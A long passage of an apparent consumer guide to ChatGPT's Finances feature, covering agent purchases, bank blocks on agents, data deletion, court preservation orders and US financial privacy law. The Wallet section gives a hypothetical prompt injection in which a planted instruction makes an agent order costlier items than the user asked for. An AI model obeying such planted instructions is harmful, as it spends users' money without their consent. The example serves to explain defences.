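**Financial memories.** The list of financial memories is under the three-dot menu on the Finances page. Deleting a memory about the home deposit would have taken away the caller's most emotional argument. Ellen would still have had to delete the conversation in which she first mentioned the deposit separately.

None of these steps makes OpenAI's own copy of the linked records more secure.

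### Agents that can spend money

Finances has read-only access, but a ChatGPT account can do more than that. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered AI agents called dots, which keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). At first, only the more expensive plans included dots. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

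On 13 November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for purchases. It is open to US Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with eligible US cards. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number.

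This is a sensible design. The substitute number limits the damage if a shop loses its customers' data, and the buyer keeps the card's usual protections in eligible disputes. The approval step also blocks an intruder who has only the ChatGPT password and cannot pass the check. It is unclear from the launch coverage whether someone who signed in on a new phone could approve a purchase with their own face. OpenAI should clarify this before it offers Wallet to more people.

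Approval protects against prompt injection only if the user reads the approval screen. Suppose a planted instruction makes a dot order two $90 phone cases when Ellen asked for one at $19. She could catch the mistake because the screen shows the items and the total, but she might miss it on her eighth approval of the day.

The launch coverage gives no spending cap for Wallet. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describe a later plan in which users would let a dot buy things without asking each time. Users would be able to limit the amount, the type of purchase or the period. These limits would then replace approval as the main protection. A cap of $50 per purchase would still allow 20 purchases costing $1,000 in total, so a weekly or monthly cap would be more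 useful.

Dots can also buy things without Wallet. Fortune reports that they can make purchases through the accounts their users connect. If a shop already has the user's card on file, Wallet's check may not apply. But OpenAI lists other safeguards, including a separate check before dots act and Custom Rules for setting preferences.

OpenAI's help page for Finances doesn't mention dots or Wallet, so it's unclear whether a dot can read linked accounts. If it can, the same agent could read bank records and strangers' web pages and also send email, which is the combination Willison warned about. If it can't, using both products adds much less risk, although an intruder who took over the login could still try to misuse each of them. Until OpenAI clarifies this, a cautious user would avoid connecting Finances and a dot with wide permissions to the same ChatGPT account.

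### Why Schwab blocks agents

The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks AI agents that try to log in as its clients, its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told financial advisers on 28 October. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports him saying that a particular agent might try 30, 40 or 50 times a week. JPMorgan Chase also blocks outside agents from acting for its retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits.

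Schwab's block covers agents that use a client's own login, which is riskier than connecting an account through Finances. The Record listed Schwab among the companies whose accounts Finances could connect when it launched. A dot signed in to a brokerage's website could do much of what the client can do there, and the read-only limit on Finances would not restrict it. That is a good reason never to give a dot a bank password, even if the bank allows dots to sign in.

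Wurster called these logins unsafe for clients and the firm, but Schwab also has business reasons to keep rival assistants out. Shares of Schwab and LPL Financial, another brokerage, fell more than 6% in one trading day on fears about Meta's agent Muse, and Schwab has since introduced its own assistant, Charley. Wurster also took the small number of blocked attempts as a sign that few clients want to use agents this way. That may be true, but the count includes only the agents Schwab detected.

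Schwab lets AI models connect through a channel it controls. It handles the sign-in and does not let them move money, though some clients already trade through them. Robinhood has gone much further, and Cohen reports that since May it has let outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. Linking a Robinhood account to Finances would let ChatGPT see the customer's holdings, while connecting an agent through Robinhood's own scheme could let that agent sell them.

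## Disconnecting accounts and deleting the data

Users can disconnect a bank account from ChatGPT at any time, but this removes only part of the data OpenAI holds. When Finances launched, de Boer warned in *ChatGPT Wants Access To Your Bank Account* that financial conversations "might live forever" in ChatGPT's logs after the user disconnected the bank. These conversations do remain after the account is disconnected, but users can delete them separately.

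### The removal steps

It makes sense to start with the connections, so that no new data arrives while the user is clearing out the old.

1. Disconnect the bank, card, loan and investment accounts. Settings > Apps > Finances disconnects Finances as a whole, and the Accounts tab on the Finances page removes one account at a time.
2. Disconnect Experian. OpenAI treats it as a separate connection, so check that it has gone too.
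3. Delete the financial memories from the three-dot menu on the Finances page.
4. Delete every conversation that mentions account data, using the three dots next to its title.
5. Open Plaid Portal and check which other apps can still reach the same accounts.

Starting with Plaid Portal would be a mistake because its "Disconnect app" button only stops future sharing, and Plaid warns that the app may keep data it has already collected. OpenAI promises to delete its copy when a user disconnects Finances or removes an account, but its help page doesn't specify whether disconnecting through Plaid also triggers deletion. The Portal's "Delete from Plaid" option erases an account's data from Plaid's systems. According to Plaid, this also stops new data from reaching any connected app, so someone who only wanted to remove ChatGPT could break their budgeting app as well.

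Deleting conversations usually takes the longest. ChatGPT can use linked data in any ordinary chat, so a conversation about a holiday or a job offer may contain account balances. Users who don't want to search for these conversations can delete all their chats at once under Settings > Data controls. Archiving a chat only hides it. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore a deleted chat, so users may want to copy anything useful first.

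An old chat may contain data that it doesn't display. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that a conversation can retain data from a connected app, and that disconnecting the app does not delete that data. Its examples are Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar, but if Finances works the same way, a chat about restaurant bills could keep the transactions ChatGPT read, even after OpenAI has deleted the main copy. An uploaded bank statement may also remain, because ChatGPT can save files separately in Library or Space. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, users have to delete those files there.

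Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory may not delete the chat, so removing a fact means deleting both. ChatGPT's general memory, under Settings > Personalization, may also have picked up financial details from ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the "Don't mention this again" option in those settings makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often but does not delete its source.

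The table shows how long each kind of data should take to disappear.

| Data | Who holds it | What triggers deletion | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced account data | OpenAI | Disconnecting Finances or removing the account | Within 30 days |
| Data tied to the ChatGPT connection | Plaid | The same disconnection | Within 30 days, according to OpenAI |
| Credit report data | OpenAI | Disconnecting Experian | Within 30 days |
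| Financial memories | OpenAI | Deleting them separately | Not stated; logs of other saved memories can last 30 days after deletion |
| Conversations | OpenAI | Deleting them separately | Gone from the user's history at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |

Disconnecting Experian doesn't affect the credit file that Experian keeps. Anyone planning to close their ChatGPT account would be wise to disconnect everything first, because OpenAI's help page for Finances doesn't explain what closing the account does to the Plaid connection.

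### One user's data, date by date

Suppose Marcus disconnects his bank accounts and Experian on 1 March 2027 and assumes he has finished. On 1 June he comes across an old savings plan in his chat history and deletes all his financial conversations, but he never thinks about the financial memories.

| Date | Bank and credit records | Conversations | Financial memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No new data arrives, but OpenAI and Plaid still hold copies | All remain | All remain |
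| 31 March | Deadline for deleting both copies | All remain | All remain |
| 1 June | Gone | Gone from Marcus's history, but possibly still on OpenAI's systems | All remain |
| 1 July | Gone | Deadline for deletion | All remain |

From 1 March to 1 June, anyone who got into Marcus's ChatGPT account could have read his salary and spending totals in the savings plan. In July, they could still have learned from his financial memories that he owes his parents money. If he had completed every step on 1 March, both his records and his chats would have been due to be deleted by 31 March.

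Marcus can export his data under Data controls to see which chats are still in his account. The export doesn't show whether OpenAI has erased the deleted chats from its systems, so he has to trust the company on that.

### What OpenAI and Plaid may keep

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat beyond its 30-day limit for security or legal reasons, and its help page sets no maximum period for either. It can also keep a chat that it has already "de-identified", meaning it has removed the link to the user's account.

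The privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas applies the de-identification exception to users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their content, as they do when they leave ChatGPT's training setting on. Once OpenAI has separated a chat from its author, deleting the original doesn't remove the de-identified copy. The shops and dates in a conversation about money could still identify its author without a name.

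The 30-day figure for Plaid's copy comes from OpenAI's help page, which adds that the deletion follows Plaid's policies. Plaid's privacy policy, in the version that took effect in December 2025, is looser and gives no number of days. It describes systems designed to delete a user's data automatically when an app removes the connection, but lists six situations in which Plaid may keep it.

Plaid may keep a user's data after they leave ChatGPT. The most common reason is probably that the user has another active connection through Plaid, such as a checking account linked to Venmo. Plaid may also keep data to provide another service the user requested, to comply with the law, or because the user agreed to a longer period. It can also keep data that it has aggregated or anonymised so that nobody can reasonably identify the user from it.

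The remaining exception covers preventing fraud, protecting privacy, providing support and investigating misuse. It is the broadest, since almost any transaction history could help detect fraud. Plaid does not say how often it relies on it.

Users can ask Plaid to delete their data through the Portal or its Privacy Request Form. Plaid accepts the form from anyone, regardless of where they live or what rights their state's law gives them. The form is better for people who have let Plaid remember their details for faster sign-in, because the Portal may not show all of that information. Plaid may ask for proof of identity and may keep some data after the request.

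### The court order that suspended deletion

The exception for legal obligations can affect many people at once. For about four and a half months in 2025, a court order stopped OpenAI from erasing most users' deleted chats.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models. It and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told the court whether it would do so voluntarily.

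On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from then on, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI explained the effect on users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which it published on 5 June, 23 days after the order. Anyone who deleted a chat in those weeks could reasonably have believed it would be gone within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. Free, Plus and Pro are three of the four plans that now include Finances.

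OpenAI appealed, and later reached an agreement with the publishers. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts associated with about 90 listed websites, most of them news sites.

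OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was storing the remaining chats, from April to September 2025, where only a small legal and security team could open them. The period probably begins in April because chats that users deleted in the month before the order had not yet been erased when it arrived.

Wang's later orders required OpenAI to hand over chats as well as keep them. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October it proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. Wang refused to reconsider in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025),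 and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

Stein found that users' privacy had enough protection. The sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with it. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found that case different, partly because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. People who link bank accounts also share their data voluntarily, so a judge might take a similar view of their records. It is unclear from coverage of the ruling whether the 20 million chats included any that users had deleted.

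The dispute over logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI and their lawyer accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the accusations included deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. These are one side's allegations, but they show the pressure on a company in litigation to keep more data than its users want. In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright dispute, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), so OpenAI may well still hold the 2025 chats.

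None of these orders involved synced account data, since Finances did not exist until May 2026. OpenAI fought the first order and had to obey it, so the orders are not evidence that it breaks its promises. They do show that a court can stop OpenAI from deleting data it has promised to delete. A court could do the same to Plaid or any budgeting app based in the United States.

Deleting data early helps, because an order to preserve data cannot bring back what a company has already erased. A similar order issued on 15 June 2027 could cover the chats that Marcus deleted two weeks earlier, but not anything that OpenAI had erased in March.

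### Why deleting a chat does not undo training

Deleting a chat erases the stored text but does not change a model that OpenAI has already trained on the conversation. That training altered the model's internal numbers, called weights, and every later piece of training text alters the same weights again.

In a model with only one weight, which starts at 10, training on one conversation might move the weight halfway towards 20, to 15. Training on a second might then move it halfway towards 0, to 7.5. If the first user then asks OpenAI to delete their conversation, subtracting the 5 that it added would leave 2.5, but a model trained only on the second conversation would have gone from 10 to 5. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the size of the second change depended on the first.

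The sure way to remove a conversation's influence on a model is to retrain the model without it, which would be far too expensive for every deleted chat. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these have removed all of the influence. OpenAI doesn't promise retraining or unlearning in its help pages on deletion.

A leak of the de-identified copy in the training data is a more realistic worry than the model repeating that data, as the leak of users' images by OpenAI's agents showed. Users can avoid both problems by turning off the training setting before discussing money. Deleting a chat quickly might also work, but OpenAI doesn't say how soon it de-identifies chats for training.

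### What temporary chats can and cannot do

A temporary chat avoids most of this work because it leaves no history or memories to delete. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company does not train on these chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Authorised staff and contractors can open users' content for a few reasons, such as investigating abuse, and OpenAI says it logs all such access.

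Temporary chats cannot use linked accounts, so the user has to type in the figures. This hardly matters for some questions. Someone who owes $6,400 at 22% interest and can pay $400 a month only needs to give ChatGPT those three numbers to learn that the debt will take just over 19 months to clear. But ChatGPT can't find a forgotten subscription without seeing the transactions.

OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether temporary chats can use existing memories. According to the Finances page, they cannot, but the page on temporary chats describes a "Personalized" version that can use memories and plugins. The Finances page may be out of date, since Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported on the Personalized version in late August 2026. It is also unclear whether "existing memories" includes financial ones. Users can avoid this uncertainty by choosing "Unpersonalized" before sending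 the first message, but they cannot switch once the conversation has started.

A temporary chat loses these protections if the user saves it, because it then becomes a regular chat, and OpenAI may train on it if the training setting is on. A court order could also cover temporary chats. The 2025 order was worded broadly enough to include them, because it applied to all logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

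## Establishing which laws bind OpenAI

OpenAI promises to delete bank records within 30 days and to follow each user's training setting. Users can rely on those promises more if someone can enforce them. In November 2026, Shannon Reid, president of the US financial advice firm Osaic, implied that nobody could. She called ChatGPT a "totally unregulated AI tool" and said there was no way she would give it her bank details, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*.

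### An adviser's complaint about a competitor

Osaic's more than 10,000 financial advisers compete with ChatGPT for people who want help with money. Reid does not object to AI in general. She uses ChatGPT herself, and Osaic is experimenting with Claude in its advisers' work. She told Cohen that she would love help finding subscriptions she overpays for, and that not everybody needs an adviser at every point in life.

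Her claim of "totally unregulated" is false, regardless of her business interest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against OpenAI if it deceives its users. State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer and privacy laws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has authority over companies that advise consumers on their individual finances or process their financial data, and Finances appears to do both.

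Nine months before Finances launched, Chris Powell, head of deposits at Citizens Bank, made a better version of the complaint. He told Money (2025) that a company outside financial services "isn't as regulated as closely" in how it shares information. Powell also works for a competitor, but his claim is accurate. Government examiners routinely inspect a bank's security and records without waiting for a complaint. No financial regulator is known to inspect OpenAI in this way, so a problem with Finances might be discovered only after it had harmed someone.

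### One pharmacy payment, three sets of duties

The customer's bank, a budgeting app and OpenAI could all have a record of the hypothetical $38.60 pharmacy payment, but each company would hold it under different rules.

| | Bank | Budgeting app | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal financial privacy law | Applies | Generally applies | Unsettled |
| Security standard | Bank regulators' standards | FTC's Safeguards Rule | Safeguards Rule if the privacy law applies; otherwise general consumer protection and state law |
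| Routine government inspections | Yes | Rarely | None known |
| Request from a federal agency | The agency must usually notify the customer | No such duty under the same law | No such duty under the same law |
| Deletion | Must keep many records for five years | Depends on the app and the state | Promised within 30 days of disconnecting |

The row on federal agencies refers to the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act generally requires an agency to tell customers before obtaining their records from a bank, so that they can object in court, with exceptions for some criminal investigations. It covers banks, credit unions, card issuers and similar lenders, but not the budgeting app or OpenAI. Other laws limit what the government can demand from technology companies, but the copy of the pharmacy record in ChatGPT lacks the Act's protection.

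OpenAI compares best with banks on data deletion. A customer cannot make a bank delete its record of a pharmacy payment, because banks have to keep records that might help investigators trace money laundering.

### Whether OpenAI is a financial institution

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, in the table's first row, has long set the federal baseline for financial privacy, mainly through notices and opt-outs, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *House Financial Services Committee Discussion Draft to Amend GLBA* (2026). A covered company must give customers a notice of what information it collects and shares, and let them opt out before it gives their information to most unrelated companies. It can share without an opt-out to process a transaction, prevent fraud or use a service provider. *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) explains that customers receive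 the notice when the relationship begins and, with some exceptions, every year after that.

These privacy rules mostly govern sharing with outsiders and put few limits on how a company uses its own customers' records. If the Act covers OpenAI, it would not clearly stop the company from training a model on bank records or using them to choose ads, as long as the records stayed inside OpenAI.

The security half of the Act would make more difference. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which applies to covered companies other than banks, requires a written security programme run by a named person. The company must encrypt customer information in storage and in transit, or use an approved alternative where encryption is impractical. It must restrict access to people who need it, log what they do, test its defences and normally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve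 the customer. If unencrypted information about 500 or more people leaks, the company must tell the FTC within 30 days. If the rule applies, OpenAI must encrypt customer information and log access to it, though its documents on Finances mention neither.

The Act defines a financial institution as "any institution the business of which is engaging in financial activities". Its list of activities comes from banking law and includes giving financial advice and processing financial data. A company doesn't have to be a bank to qualify, and the FTC counts tax preparers and credit counsellors, for example.

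The FTC's rule covers companies "significantly engaged" in a financial activity, which arguably includes OpenAI. The agency has said that the two most important factors are whether the company has a formal arrangement with the customer and how often it does this kind of work. For example, the rule covers a shop that issues its own credit card but not a bar that lets a regular run up a tab. Finances looks much more like the credit card, because users sign up, connect their accounts and get continuing advice about their own money, and OpenAI offers this to every adult in the United States who has a personal ChatGPT plan. Finances also does the job of a budgeting app, and it would be odd if the same records lost their legal protection because ChatGPT has other uses too.

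OpenAI could reply that it is not a financial institution, because its business is general-purpose AI and Finances is one feature among many. It could cite *American Bar Association v. FTC*, in which a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2005 that the agency could not treat law firms as financial institutions merely because some lawyers give tax and estate advice. The court did not think the statutory phrase "the business of which is engaging in financial activities" described a law firm.

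The first argument seems stronger for Finances. The court was also reluctant to let a federal agency take over regulating lawyers, which states have always done. No one licenses chatbots the way states license lawyers. But no court or regulator is known to have decided the question for OpenAI.

OpenAI has not taken a position in its terms for Finances on whether the Act covers it, and its help page doesn't mention the Act. On that page, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is an investment adviser, broker-dealer or tax preparer, but a company can be none of these and still be a financial institution. Many covered companies use a standard federal form headed "What does [company] do with your personal information?" If OpenAI gave Finances users this form, that would be a sign that it considers itself covered.

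Even if OpenAI is not a financial institution, the Act may restrict how it passes on customer records it receives from one. It is less clear how that restriction works when the customer asks for the transfer, as Finances users do through Plaid.

Congress has considered updating the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The GUARD Financial Data Act, which House Republicans unveiled in April 2026, would limit what financial institutions collect and disclose to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026). It would also expand the notices companies give about AI and data retention. A companion bill, the SECURE Data Act, would set privacy rules for the rest of the economy and exempt institutions that Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers, as ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans unveil data privacy bills* (2026)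 explains. Even if both bills passed, someone would still have to decide whether Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers OpenAI. The bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### The suspended rule on sharing bank data

The CFPB wrote a different federal rule with apps like Finances in mind. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their own accounts. The CFPB's rule, issued in October 2024, specified how banks had to provide that information and what apps could do with it.

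Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* lists the main limits on apps. An app could use the data only as reasonably necessary for the product the consumer requested. It would need separate, express consent for targeted advertising, cross-selling or reselling the data. Consent would last at most one year.

The first two limits would address the gaps in OpenAI's terms better than Gramm-Leach-Bliley does, because they restrict an app's own use of the data. If the Free user with $6,400 of card debt linked their accounts to get a repayment plan, OpenAI could use the balances to write the plan, but it would need the user's separate agreement to use them to choose an ad for a debt consolidation loan.

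It is less clear whether the rule allows OpenAI to train models on this data. The rule lets an app use data to improve the product the consumer asked for, so OpenAI could argue that training on transactions makes Finances better at sorting them. That argument would be harder to make for a general model that also writes code for businesses, since the user asked for help with a budget.

The one-year limit would protect people who link an account and forget about it. Someone who linked a checking account on 1 March 2027 would have to approve the connection again by 1 March 2028. If they did not, OpenAI would have to stop collecting new records. It would also have to stop using and keeping the old ones, unless it still needed them to provide what the user had requested. OpenAI's current terms set no expiry date for these connections.

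Even in full force, the rule would not cover everything in Finances. It applies to credit cards and to consumer accounts used for electronic payments, such as checking accounts, but not to mortgages or student loans. A New York bill introduced in March 2026 would cover all consumer financial products, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bill was still in committee in June, according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) on Consumer Finance Monitor, the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog.

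Banks challenged the CFPB's rule in court as soon as it came out. Under new leadership, the agency came to oppose the rule and announced in August 2025 that it would reconsider it. Judge Danny Reeves of the federal court in eastern Kentucky then barred the agency from enforcing the rule, finding that it probably went beyond what Congress had authorised. The first compliance deadline, which had been moved to 30 June 2026, passed without effect, and the appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule.

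In early August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. After it does, the public will have time to comment before any rule becomes final.

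States might try to enforce the 2024 rule themselves. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the rule remains on the books and that the injunction binds only the CFPB. Those are weak grounds for relying on the rule, because the court has also delayed its compliance dates, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule*. Finances also uses private agreements between Plaid and the banks rather than access compelled by the rule, so OpenAI could argue that it never took on the duties that come with compelled access.

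Most of the argument over the rewrite has been about fees. The 2024 rule stopped banks from charging for access, and the CFPB has considered letting them charge after a number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Fees could matter to a free service that may check an account several times a day. But the limits on secondary use of data matter more for privacy, and the CFPB might loosen them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The Consumer Federation of America and the American Economic Liberties Project urged the agency to keep these limits in a joint comment, which the Federation summarised in *CFA and AELP Urge CFPB to Maintain Core Protections in Section 1033* (2025).

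In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB also asked what would happen if only people and companies with a fiduciary duty to the consumer could use the access right on the consumer's behalf. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary. Under such a limit, Finances could still operate, but only with banks that chose to cooperate or agreed to terms with Plaid.

### Holding OpenAI to its word

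The FTC can act on a broken promise without first deciding whether OpenAI is a financial institution. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most businesses. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If OpenAI kept synced account data for a year after a user disconnected, and none of its stated exceptions applied, its promise to delete the data within 30 days would be strong evidence against it.

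The agency brought a similar case in 2023, when it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep users' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook and other advertising companies. BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went to customers.

The terms for Finances don't mention ads, so if OpenAI used bank records to choose ads, the FTC would find it harder to prove that the company had broken a promise. The FTC could still argue that OpenAI had misled people by leaving out something important, or that the practice was unfair. An explicit promise not to use the records this way would be easier to enforce than either argument would be to prove.

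The FTC has been looking into OpenAI's compliance with consumer protection law since 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025). That inquiry began long before Finances launched. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

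No public information connects the subpoenas to Finances. A request for privacy policies could cover documents about bank data, but that is a guess. By June 2026, a group of states was also investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), but that investigation isn't known to cover Finances either.

No member of Congress is known to have written a public letter about the feature, and no regulator has announced an inquiry into it. Agencies often keep investigations confidential, so one could be under way, but no public evidence supports critics who say that regulators are already pursuing OpenAI over bank data.

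### California's privacy rights

The California Consumer Privacy Act, one of the strongest state privacy laws, gives residents the right to see the personal information a large company holds about them, to have it deleted, and to stop the company from selling it or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising. The state's attorney general has reprimanded several companies for failing to answer requests to see data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

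California's privacy law exempts information that a company handles under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act's security rule covers OpenAI only if the company is a financial institution, and in that case Californians lose most of their state rights over the bank records they share with Finances. Customers of budgeting apps are in this position.

If the state law does apply, a Californian could ask OpenAI to delete their data, and the company would have 45 days to respond, or up to 90 with an extension. That is longer than the 30 days OpenAI already promises, but the request would have legal force, and it could cover financial memories and chats that remain after a user disconnects a bank.

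A company can refuse to honor the right if it needs the data for security, legal obligations or some internal uses that the customer would expect. The law also limits the right to information collected "from the consumer", so OpenAI could argue that it excludes transactions that came from a bank through Plaid. The customer could reasonably respond that they arranged the transfer.

Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of "sensitive" information. Under this law, that includes health information and account numbers combined with a password or access code, but not every transaction. A payment to a fertility clinic might therefore qualify, while one to a betting site probably wouldn't.

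If Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers OpenAI, a California financial privacy law may also protect users in that state. It generally requires a financial institution to get a customer's written consent before sharing their information with an unrelated company, whereas the federal law lets the institution share it unless the customer opts out. Many other states' privacy laws exempt financial institutions more broadly, so users outside California may have fewer rights.

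### What a fiduciary would owe the user

The Next Web objected that ChatGPT, unlike a human adviser, does not have to act in the client's interest. This objection concerns advice as well as privacy. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, speaking to The Record, similarly questioned a tool that lacks professional advisers' obligations "to protect clients' privacy and act in their best interests".

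The comparison is fair only for registered investment advisers, who must give advice that suits a client's circumstances (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests ahead of the client's (the duty of loyalty). Other people who give financial advice owe less. A broker who earns commissions must act in a customer's best interest when making a recommendation, but usually has no continuing duty to watch over the account. Many advisers at firms like Osaic work in both roles. The company behind a budgeting app normally owes users neither a duty of care nor a duty of loyalty.

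Loyalty would matter most if ChatGPT began recommending products for a fee, as in the earlier example of the two credit cards. A fiduciary could accept a fee only after clearly explaining the conflict of interest and getting the client's consent, and would still have to recommend a card that served the client. OpenAI's terms for Finances contain no comparable commitment. General consumer law sets a lower standard, under which OpenAI could not lie about a fee.

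The difference in confidentiality is smaller than the objection implies. As a fiduciary, an adviser cannot profit from a client's secrets without the client's informed consent, so one who heard about a divorce could not quietly sell that fact to a mortgage broker. Federal rules also require registered advisers to protect customer records and report serious breaches to the people affected, generally within 30 days. But advisers can share some information under the same notice-and-opt-out system as banks. Unlike a lawyer's, their conversations with clients have no general protection from a subpoena, so a court could demand an adviser's notes, much as one ordered OpenAI to preserve chats.

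OpenAI's disclaimer also doesn't settle its legal status, because under US law that depends on what a business does. The law defines an investment adviser as someone paid to advise others about securities such as shares and funds. Software can meet this definition. Automated services such as Betterment manage portfolios as registered advisers and owe clients a fiduciary duty.

OpenAI would say that Finances only provides information, and the adviser law exempts publishers of general investment commentary. But ChatGPT can review a particular user's holdings and answer questions about them, which is hardly general commentary. The more specific those answers become, the weaker the disclaimer looks. Advice about restaurant spending or credit card debt isn't about securities, so most of what people do with Finances would fall outside the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces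 it, has not publicly said how it views the feature.

### What a user could recover

A user's chances of getting money back depend mostly on whether the harm is a stolen payment, a loss of privacy or bad advice.

Customers are best protected against stolen payments, and that protection comes from their bank. If a thief uses a stolen debit card or access code, federal law generally limits the customer's loss to $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it. After that, the loss can rise to $500, and it can go higher if the customer doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them. The limit for a credit card is $50.

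Ellen, the invented victim who moved $11,200 to a scammer's "safe" account, made the transfer herself, so it would probably not count as unauthorised. If the caller had tricked her into reading out a security code and then moved the money, the CFPB's guidance would treat the payment as unauthorised. This distinction could decide whether she loses all her savings, and it doesn't depend on where the scammer learned about her tyres.

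This distinction is harder to apply to AI agents that can make payments. Lawyers expect the growing use of agents in financial transactions to test consumer law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. If a customer gives an agent their bank login, the bank may treat the agent's mistakes as payments the customer authorised. Finances avoids this problem as long as its access stays read-only.

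If Ellen tried to recover her savings from OpenAI instead, she would have to show that the company caused her loss, for example through poor security. OpenAI's contract could also limit how much she recovered. The Terms of Use that took effect in December 2024 capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a Free user could recover up to $100, a Plus subscriber about $240, and someone on the $100-a-month Pro plan about $1,200. The terms also sent most US disputes to private arbitration and gave new users 30 days to opt out. Courts don't always enforce such terms, and users should check the current version, but opting out in time is free.

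OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells customers not to enter full card numbers, security codes or PINs into ChatGPT. If a customer did so anyway, OpenAI would probably raise it in a dispute.

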